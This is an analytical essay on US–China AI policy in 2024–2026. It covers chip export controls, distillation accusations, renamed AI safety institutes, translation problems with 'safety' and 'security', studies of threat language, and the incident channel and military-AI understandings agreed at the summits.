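In early September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the capabilities of models such as Claude and GPT through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of wanting a monopoly, according to AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

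On 15 September, Bessent told a congressional committee that the practice was theft and stressed the importance of denying other countries advanced chips (Hürriyet Daily News, *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead*, 2026). Five days later he proposed the incident channel. A government can want to keep its models from a rival and still want to hear about the rival's accidents, because an accident alert need not include anything worth stealing.

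In November, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had run Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and US intelligence believes the Megaspeed executive was spying for China, according to The Straits Times. Days later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on rented computing power.

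Chinese companies cannot legally buy the best American chips, but they have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that would give companies from China and other restricted countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's Treasury therefore leads the AI dialogue with China and also helped write one of the year's main restrictions on Chinese AI.

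The Nvidia affair explains the timing of the rule better than its content. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill on remote access the year before, and the House had passed it (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, 2026). In May 2026 the Commerce Department had issued guidance reminding exporters that they needed licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world (Quartz, 2026). The business reason for closing the gap was also growing. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

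The scandal added pressure on Lutnick. Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, demanded to know why the department had done nothing after a classified warning in May. The department replied that it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

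Trump also made light of the spying allegation. In securitisation theory's terms, officials and legislators had made a claim about a hostile power but failed to persuade Trump, the most important member of their audience. His administration issued the rule anyway. He flew to Asia the same day and met Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised at the meeting to cooperate more on AI.

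### The race argument against regulation

The security argument against regulating AI in the US is that safety rules would slow American AI companies, China would not slow down, and the country that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage. If all three are true, regulation would hand power to a rival. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". He has resisted calls for a slowdown on the grounds that it would help China catch up, according to AP's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).

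Whether each premise holds depends on the rule. A long pause in training would certainly slow a company, but a duty to report accidents would barely slow it. The premise about China is also less certain than it sounds, because Beijing regulates AI too and issued the third version of its safety framework in September 2026, as PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. If the only obstacle to a safety rule is that China would not follow it, the natural remedy is an agreement that binds both countries. Amodei draws roughly this conclusion, though he also wants to keep the chip controls.

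Technology companies have often made the race argument. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) described how AI companies and their investors had moved in two years from promising benefits for all humanity to warning about China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently warned that a Chinese lead would allow Beijing to force companies to share user data. Werner thought the companies wanted public money and favourable rules, and that presenting China as a threat was almost the only way to get both American parties to support such spending. She also pointed out that Chinese leaders could hear the argument and, if they believed that losing meant permanent subjugation, would either race harder or try to stop everyone, perhaps by disrupting the supply of advanced chips.

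He and Heeks found similar suspicions throughout the critical literature. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, those companies and their allies used the arms race argument to resist rules on competition, privacy and accountability for algorithms. Others wrote that companies and defence agencies used it to get more government investment. In China, the main promoter is said to be the state. He and Heeks cite Jinghan Zeng, a scholar who argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. Officials in each country can then cite the other's rhetoric as further evidence of a threat.

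The review is limited evidence that "AI cold war" rhetoric affects policy. He and Heeks searched for publications containing that phrase, which probably attracts writers with strong views on the subject, and summarised them without testing whether the rhetoric had changed any policy. One of the criticisms they report has also become less convincing. Critics used to argue that Americans exaggerated China's abilities, citing figures such as 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones. By September 2026, the best Chinese models were, by some measures, as capable as American ones and often cheaper.

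Almost every position on AI and China suits some company. Nvidia, which makes money by selling chips abroad, attacked the Biden administration's controls in January 2025 as "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure". Altman, who had warned about a Chinese lead in 2024, said in September 2026 that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Bessent suspected the large AI companies of seeking regulations to protect themselves from smaller competitors. The fact that somebody profits from an argument is therefore a reason to check it carefully rather than reject it.

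### Testing the pattern

Accidents would plausibly draw attention to the AI system, and theft to the rival. The table lists the main cases.

| Event | Danger named | Main demand | Effect on talks with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | China | Win the race; tighter chip controls | None visible |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Foreign users of models with imperfect safeguards | Licences for foreign access | None visible |
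| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI's managers; AI agents | Testing, disclosure, liability | Agents became a topic |
| Australian breach, announced September 2026 | OpenAI; technology without safeguards | Inquiry and possible charges | Australia was not a party |
| Distillation accusations, September 2026 | Chinese developers | Protection of models and chips | Talks went ahead within days |
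| Nvidia affair, November 2026 | Chinese buyers and an alleged spy | Licences for rented computing power | Summit went ahead |

The part about theft holds, but it is almost true by definition, since alleging theft implies a thief. The part about accidents is only half right, because politicians did turn their attention away from foreign rivals but blamed the company at least as readily as the system. DeepSeek and Mythos fit neither part. R1 was a commercial product that Americans saw as a national challenge, and the flaw in Fable was a safety problem that officials treated as a problem of foreign access.

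Two press conferences in Beijing offer some support for the idea that a government's response to a warning about AI depends on what the warning names as the threat. On 14 September, reporters asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about Amodei's essay, which called for a slowdown but also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger. Guo warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported. Asked the next day about American experts' fears of AI itself, he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". Guo thus rejected a warning that named China but partly endorsed one that named the technology. Two press conferences are weak evidence, although these were unusually close in time and subject.

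The order of events suggests that none of them caused the national framing. Washington began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT brought AI to most people's attention. The January 2025 rule came before DeepSeek's R1, and the May 2026 guidance came before the Nvidia affair. In each case officials already had the argument, and often the measure, before the event. The event gave them a date and an example to cite, and sometimes made it impossible for a domestic opponent to keep refusing. Conversely, the Australian breach was as dramatic as any event in the table but produced very little talk of survival.

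The two governments kept talking even when one accused the other, and the timing of their summits may explain the course of the talks better than the accusations do. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology just before he meets Xi. Some of the security language may therefore be bargaining, which would fit with how readily Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for rare earths. The accusations may still have narrowed what the governments were willing to discuss, which a list of meetings would not show.

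All the accidents in the table began inside American companies, so American officials could hardly blame China for them. Chinese officials also had little reason to feel attacked, because none of the accidents is known to have damaged a Chinese government system. The table has no example of the harder case, in which an AI agent from one rival is found in the other's critical systems.

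## The offices and official vocabulary that carry the framing

An office that a government sets up or renames at the time of an accident or a spying case can keep its staff, partners and list of tasks for years, though the event itself leaves the news within weeks. People who join the office later learn from its mandate which dangers matter, and many never hear the speech that led to it. Britain and the United States rewrote the mandates of their AI safety institutes in 2025, and in October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of coordinating American AI policy. Chinese officials had less need to rename anything, because the usual Chinese word for "safety" also means "security".

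### Britain's institute

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit that a Chinese vice-minister attended. The government asked the institute to study every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference, where governments mostly discuss wars and alliances. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new focus is on people using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

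Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. They had some grounds, since the institute had already tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate, and on bias that is plainly right. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that other parts of the technology department would deal with bias. The renaming therefore left weapons and crime with an institute that now had "security" in its name and returned bias to ordinary policy.

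The new mandate names no rival country. Kyle told the institute to test models wherever they came from, and kept in scope the possibility that models might cause harm without anyone misusing them. He identified the threat as people who might use AI against British institutions and the British way of life, which leaves room for cooperation with any government that fears the same people. But a written statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), promised to share the institute's research "with our allies". That wording gives no support to a British official who wants to send Chinese researchers a method of testing models for biological dangers, though it doesn't forbid it.

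The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected less to the UK institute's new name than to its partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now saw the partnership as a step towards using the most advanced AI in defence, where weaknesses in the systems could themselves endanger national security.

### America's institute

The Biden administration set up the American AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department to understand and define the risks of AI and advise on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its new tasks. The center would test models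 for "demonstrable risks" such as help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons. It would compare American systems with "adversary AI systems" and search the adversary systems for backdoors and malign foreign influence. Abroad, it would guard American technology against burdensome regulation and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

Lutnick complained in the same statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was telling American companies that the government would stop using security to justify regulating them, while giving the center new security work directed at foreign systems. If the center finds a hidden weakness in an American model, it can help the developer fix it under a voluntary agreement, whereas the same weakness in a Chinese model would fall under the search for backdoors.

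Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. Its testing history supports MacKenzie. In November 2024, still under Biden, the institute had formed a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments to test AI for national security risks. Carvao has the better case on foreign relations, because the institute's earlier job of studying AI risks did not require it to seek dominance.

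The center is an obvious American candidate for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent announced in November 2026, since it tests advanced models and belongs to NIST, a standards agency used to working with foreigners. But its Chinese counterparts can read its task list, and would have reason to wonder whether explaining their methods might also help it look for faults in Chinese products. No official has said that the center will take part, so its participation is an inference from its mandate.

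The new words soon reappeared in other documents. In June 2026 the Federal Register (2026) published an order on AI innovation and security in which Trump promised to enhance "our global AI dominance" and protect American inventions from "theft by adversaries". The order gave an early task to the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for protecting military and classified networks. An official who drafts the next order will probably start from this one, and can repeat the word "adversaries" without having to argue again that they exist.

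### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. He has three deputies, from the competition regulator, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Trump's previous AI adviser, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist who held the title of "AI czar" informally, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Comparing the two mandates therefore partly means comparing the backgrounds of the two men.

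DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, observed that the intelligence director now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Yet the mandate of the "Super Intelligence Force" contains little of the language expected of a spy chief. Trump asked the force to keep America in the lead and to protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans, and told it to consult consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) reports that its charter covers risks to banks, energy, transport, farming and water, along with civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. The force also used mostly the vocabulary of risk at its first official meeting, on 15 October, when it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical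 infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of and accountability for models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

The force gives a mixed result on the earlier test of whether a claim of threat has succeeded. Its founding announcement contains no claim about survival, but a security professional is in charge. The agencies had also sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models because of the possible danger to cybersecurity and national security, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

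Clayton's career is a reason not to read too much into the title. He was a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and he became intelligence director only in the summer of 2026. He has pointed to how financial regulators manage risk as a model for AI. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reported that he also told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". He therefore uses "risk" for losing to a rival as well as for accidents.

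The charter raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The answer could affect the incident channel with China, because the US government can only warn China about accidents it knows about. If companies had to report to an intelligence agency first, officials there might classify the details before anyone decided what to tell China, whereas details reported to a civilian regulator might be easier to share. Trump's announcement gives the force no part in talks with China. On 29 September, four days after the White House published the agreement on the channel, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

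That same day Trump also changed the technology's official name. His executive order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* printed in full, directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". He had told the United Nations the week before that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order praises American inventors and does not mention China or any threat. It was meant to make AI more popular at a time when 71% of respondents in a poll cited by Hindustan Times wanted stricter guardrails.

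The new name could still cause trouble in agreements. For now "SI" has the same legal definition as "AI", so the American and Chinese sentences about the channel cover the same incidents. But Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. If Congress adopted a narrower one, a faulty hospital program might count as an incident in Beijing but not in Washington. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but American officials who want to warn about those systems must now find another name.

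### Anquan

In English, "safety" usually suggests protection from accidents, and "security" protection from people who mean harm. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. The words around it often make the sense clear, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) or *guojia anquan* (national security), but "AI *anquan*" could mean either. The old and new names of the British institute normally translate into the same Chinese phrase, so a Chinese reader might not notice Kyle's change.

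The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", and Chinese translators choose differently for different readers. In September 2024, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards published the first version of what its English edition calls the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. *Anquan* appears in both the committee's name, where it is translated as "security", and the framework's title, where it is translated as "safety".

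The ambiguity makes joint texts easier to sign. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that China co-sponsored. The UN's Chinese version uses *anquan* for "safe" and *kekao* ("reliable") for "secure". States could adopt the resolution without settling whether it was about accidents or attackers, which did no harm in a statement of principle.

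The ambiguity between "safety" and "security" could do harm in an agreement that creates duties. If the two governments promised to report "AI safety incidents" to each other, American officials would probably expect reports of malfunctions. In the Chinese text, the same duty could extend to a leak of state secrets, or to a chatbot whose answers the authorities thought might cause unrest. An American who reads "AI security" in a translated Chinese proposal may make the opposite mistake and suspect a military purpose in a plan for product testing. The September 2026 sentences avoid the problem by using neither word, but they leave "incident" undefined. Listing the events that each side must report would work better than any choice of noun.

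### Who speaks for China

Chinese leaders made AI part of national security well before the current talks. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called the technology a new focus of international competition. Jinghan Zeng's 2021 article *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* was one of the first to apply securitization theory to Chinese AI policy. It linked the plan's language to old anxieties about technological backwardness and to the Communist Party's concern for its hold on power. Zeng describes a largely domestic audience for this language.

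Chinese bodies that deal with foreigners mostly speak of humanity and development. The Foreign Ministry promotes the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. The science ministry sent its vice-minister to the British summit a few weeks later. Since February 2025 China has also had a rough counterpart to foreign safety institutes, a network of universities, laboratories and state-backed research institutes that mainly represents China in discussions abroad. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name puts development before *anquan*.

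Individual scientists are another channel. Through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western researchers have issued joint statements in which they warn of catastrophic risks to humanity and call for international governance. These statements carry the prestige of their signatories but do not bind any government. Chinese security bodies address foreigners less often, but the Ministry of State Security commented on AI agents in its article on the German website incident, and the cybersecurity standards committee publishes its framework in English.

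A foreign government can therefore hear several versions of Chinese policy, depending on whom it asks. None of these bodies has quite the same role as the British or American institute, and the ones that talk most easily to foreigners may not be the ones that would handle an incident.

### Counting the language of threat and risk

Two studies have tried to measure these differences in official language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together. "Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times.

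The clearest contrast in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's study of 25 texts is between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the executive order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the commission wrote about threats and the White House about risks. Most of the technical and scientific texts treated humanity as what needed protection. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken, used no security framing.

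These figures come from a small sample that the researchers picked by hand, so they cannot establish how common each framing is in American government. The article also reports no check on whether a second person would have assigned the same codes. More basically, a code can measure a text's subject instead of the attitude it expresses, so a neutral text about a military subject would score highly for "militarization". The highest share, 43.7%, came from a Congressional Research Service report written to explain military uses of AI to legislators.

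Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. Earlier comparisons, including one from 2024 that they cite, had found that governments share words such as "safety" and "risk" but part ways once they write detailed rules. Guo and Zhang wanted to know whether the words themselves meant the same thing. They moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then scored each pair:

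$$\text{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

Here *P(x)* is the share of windows that contain one term, *P(y)* the share that contain the other, and *P(x,y)* the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. The paper used the pairs to build a network for each jurisdiction, then measured how many links each term had and how well connected its neighbours were.

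| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with most links | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Terms with the best-connected neighbours | conformity assessment, notified body | education, employment | generated content, labelling |
| Terms closest to "safety" or *anquan* | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

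Guo and Zhang argue that the three governments regulate different things under one name. The EU certifies a product, the United States improves the reliability of a system, and China keeps a piece of social infrastructure stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think technical adjustments cannot overcome it.

The European result is solid, because "health" and "safety" appear together in hundreds of windows. The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in just 15 windows, which is the number a single mention produces when a 15-word window slides past it. The claim that Americans understand safety as engineering may therefore rest on one sentence. The only American document the article names is Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

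The Chinese result also needs care because Guo and Zhang compare *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, with the English word "safety" alone. Some of its closeness to "stability" could come from this broader meaning, and a fairer comparison would have merged "safety" and "security" in the English texts. They also describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that joins technical terms to political ones, but in their appendix it has exactly as many links as "safety" has in the American and European networks. Its betweenness, the usual measure of how far a term bridges others, is 0.051, compared with 0.286 for "algorithm".

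A shared word is poor evidence of a shared purpose, but it does not follow that coordination is close to impossible. Two governments can agree to report any AI agent that enters a power grid even if one cares about reliability and the other about public order.

### The office or the party in power

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer two explanations for why some texts in their sample use a threat framing and others a risk framing. A body's mandate may influence how it writes, so that a national security commission tends to describe threats. The party in power may also influence the framing, since most of the threat texts date from Trump's first term and most of the risk texts from Biden's. They lean towards the mandate explanation and call the evidence on party inconclusive.

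Their two main documents cannot settle the matter because they differ in both respects. They list the commission's text as its interim report of November 2019, when Trump was president. However, 696 mentions of China would be more plausible in the commission's final report, which ran to more than 700 pages and came out in March 2021. If that is the text they coded, both documents date from Biden's presidency, and the president's party cannot explain the contrast.

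A better method is to compare offices under the same president. Under Biden, the 2023 order referred to risks, while Blinken's speech referred to neither risks nor threats. In the same period, a commission that advises Congress on the security implications of relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, justified chip controls by pointing to "foreign adversaries" while her department also ran the AI Safety Institute. The language also varied during Trump's first term. His 2019 order on AI stressed protecting the American advantage, but a 2020 order on the government's use of AI read more like Biden's. This suggests that the language depends more on an office's mandate than on the president, or more exactly on the task, since the Commerce Department used different language for export controls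 and for testing.

The renamed institutes, however, show that an office's mandate depends on politics. The American institute stayed in the same agency, but its mandate gained a reference to "adversary AI systems" within five months of a change of president. A Labour government renamed the British institute, so such changes are not simply a habit of the right. Kyle gave public expectations as a reason. The timing suggests that Britain also wanted to align with the United States, though nobody has shown that this caused the change. Three days before the announcement in Munich, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration.

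The most likely explanation combines the two. Political leaders decide which office handles AI and what its mandate says, and the office keeps using those terms after the leaders have moved on to other issues. The evidence that offices keep the terms is weaker, because no published study follows one office's texts through several changes of government. A fairer test may be possible in early 2027, when the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run out. If the science advisers also deliver the report it commissioned, researchers will have two documents on some of the same dangers, written under the same president by offices with very different mandates.

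## The United States–China talks from 2024 to 2026

The National Security Council led the American side in the first formal talks on AI between the United States and China, in May 2024, but the Treasury led it when the two governments took up the subject again in September 2026. Offices tend to describe dangers in terms of their mandates, so the change suggests that Washington had begun to treat the talks more as ordinary policy. Officials' statements at each meeting, and the audiences they addressed, only partly support that interpretation.

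### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks when they met in California in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese.

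In separate statements, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations had come to discuss shared risks, but each named the other government as part of the danger. American officials had announced beforehand that their technology controls were not open to negotiation, so the Chinese objection could not lead to concessions. The meeting produced no agreed measure, and the two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

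Presidents Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. In the Lima statement, the danger is a machine starting a nuclear war, and neither country is the enemy. Neither leader said that humanity might not survive, but the statement is the closest the talks have come to a shared claim on humanity's behalf.

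The promise was also easy to make. The United States, Britain and France had already committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The leaders did not define control or provide any way to verify it. A president who has four minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation is formally in control but may have little real choice.

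### From trade talks to a summit, 2026

Trump and Xi led the next meeting themselves, in Beijing in May 2026. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and shared positions on Iran and North Korea. The article mentions no agreement on AI, though the leaders may have discussed it. The summit mattered for the later AI talks because it created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment and strengthened the economic channel through which those talks would run.

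Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI on the weekend of 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. A Commerce Ministry spokesman called the discussion the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The round also covered tariff cuts, the two new boards and the extension of a trade arrangement made in Kuala Lumpur. According to Berkowitz, Bessent's main concern that weekend was creating the incident channel.

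When Bessent linked the channel to national security, he described the threat as an incident, which could begin in either country. He was speaking during a trade negotiation, and his counterparts had come to discuss tariffs.

Trump and Xi opened the Washington summit on 24 September with remarks at the White House. Trump listed "security, technology and super intelligence" among the pressing issues, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control and make it useful to people. He described economic competition as a race without winners and losers, in which each side tries to catch up with the other. Trump holds almost the opposite view of the AI race, that whoever wins AI wins.

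### Two accounts of the September summit

The American account is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted with its own introduction. ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passage that the Chinese State Council published. For the military item, the comparison below relies on an Associated Press report that describes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page statement, which ABC News carried as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

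| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Topics | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreement to set one up for "SI incidents" | Agreement to set one up for "AI incidents" |
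| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout the passage |
| Crisis communications between the militaries | Not listed in the reprint | Agreement to sign a memorandum of understanding |

The AI passages are so alike that negotiators almost certainly agreed on a shared text, in which each side then used its own term for the technology. Both passages refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments counted the 20 September conversation as an earlier one. Both governments also described their overall relationship as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reported that Xi and Trump settled on this description over tea at the White House.

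The placement of the AI passage differs more than its wording. The White House put it under the heading "Making the world safer for Americans", near Iran, North Korea and Trump's call for arms control talks with Russia and China, and gave the trade boards a separate heading. The Chinese Commerce Ministry had presented the AI talks that same week as part of the trade consultations. Readers would therefore take the dialogue for a safety matter from the American document and an economic one from the ministry's statement.

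The heading is the closest the American account comes to a securitising move, since it identifies who needs protection, but it isn't very close. The same heading covers the two countries' plans to host international summits, their alliance in the Second World War, and business and consumer confidence. The White House wrote the document to show American voters what the president had obtained for them, and "safer" seems to have been a convenient label for anything that wasn't trade. In the passage, the White House doesn't call China a threat or ask anyone to accept an unusual measure.

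The Chinese account gave more detail on military matters. The memorandum would strengthen communication between the two armed forces in a crisis, and it could matter more than the AI channel if an AI incident affected a military system. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to keep the relationship stable beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

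The effort met an early difficulty on 29 September, when Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. The same day, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's remark did not cancel the dialogue, and his treasury secretary kept preparing for it.

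### The round planned for November

A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems at their next meeting in November.

Yuyuan Tantian wanted the talks to cover how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also wanted them to cover what to report through the incident channel, how quickly, and what should follow if a government fails to report. Finally, it wanted the talks to give more countries a voice. These were Chinese preferences and may not have matched the agreed agenda. Still, most of them would suit a meeting between two regulators, and consequences for failing to report would make the arrangement firmer than anything the governments had published.

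Bessent described the American aims on 10 November, at the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said the dialogue should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. He expected the two sides to exchange testing methods and share practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

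The guests were mostly people with a professional interest in good relations with China. Chinese ambassador Xie Feng also spoke and called for cooperation to be the main theme. Phoenix's *Bessent: US to focus on "super intelligence" with China at Shenzhen APEC* (2026) reported that Bessent put shared goals above competing interests and reviewed the year's trade results, including tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. This framing focused on risk and covered both countries.

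Neither government seems to have said publicly whether the November round took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *China–US AI dialogue to open* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, within the trade mechanism, and that their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *The China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. No outcome appears to have been made public by early December.

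Officials described both earlier meetings, in Geneva and at the September trade talks, within days, so silence after 27 November would be a little surprising if the round had gone ahead as planned. That silence is only weak evidence that the round did not take place, and it does not show that either side cancelled. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggested that the "next exchange" in the September text meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, but the later report of a separate date makes this less likely. The only exchange that certainly took place is the one on 20 September, five days before the White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue. Its known result is the agreement to set up the channel.

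In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such discussions would come close to product regulation, and they fit the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected. They would also be harder than sending alerts, because each government would have to explain what it requires of its own companies.

### Shenzhen and humans in military decisions

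Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on the military use of AI, and called the agreement very important. The administration had thus moved in ten days from testing and accident alerts to the conduct of war, where one would most expect security language.

Bessent worded the understanding in three ways. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

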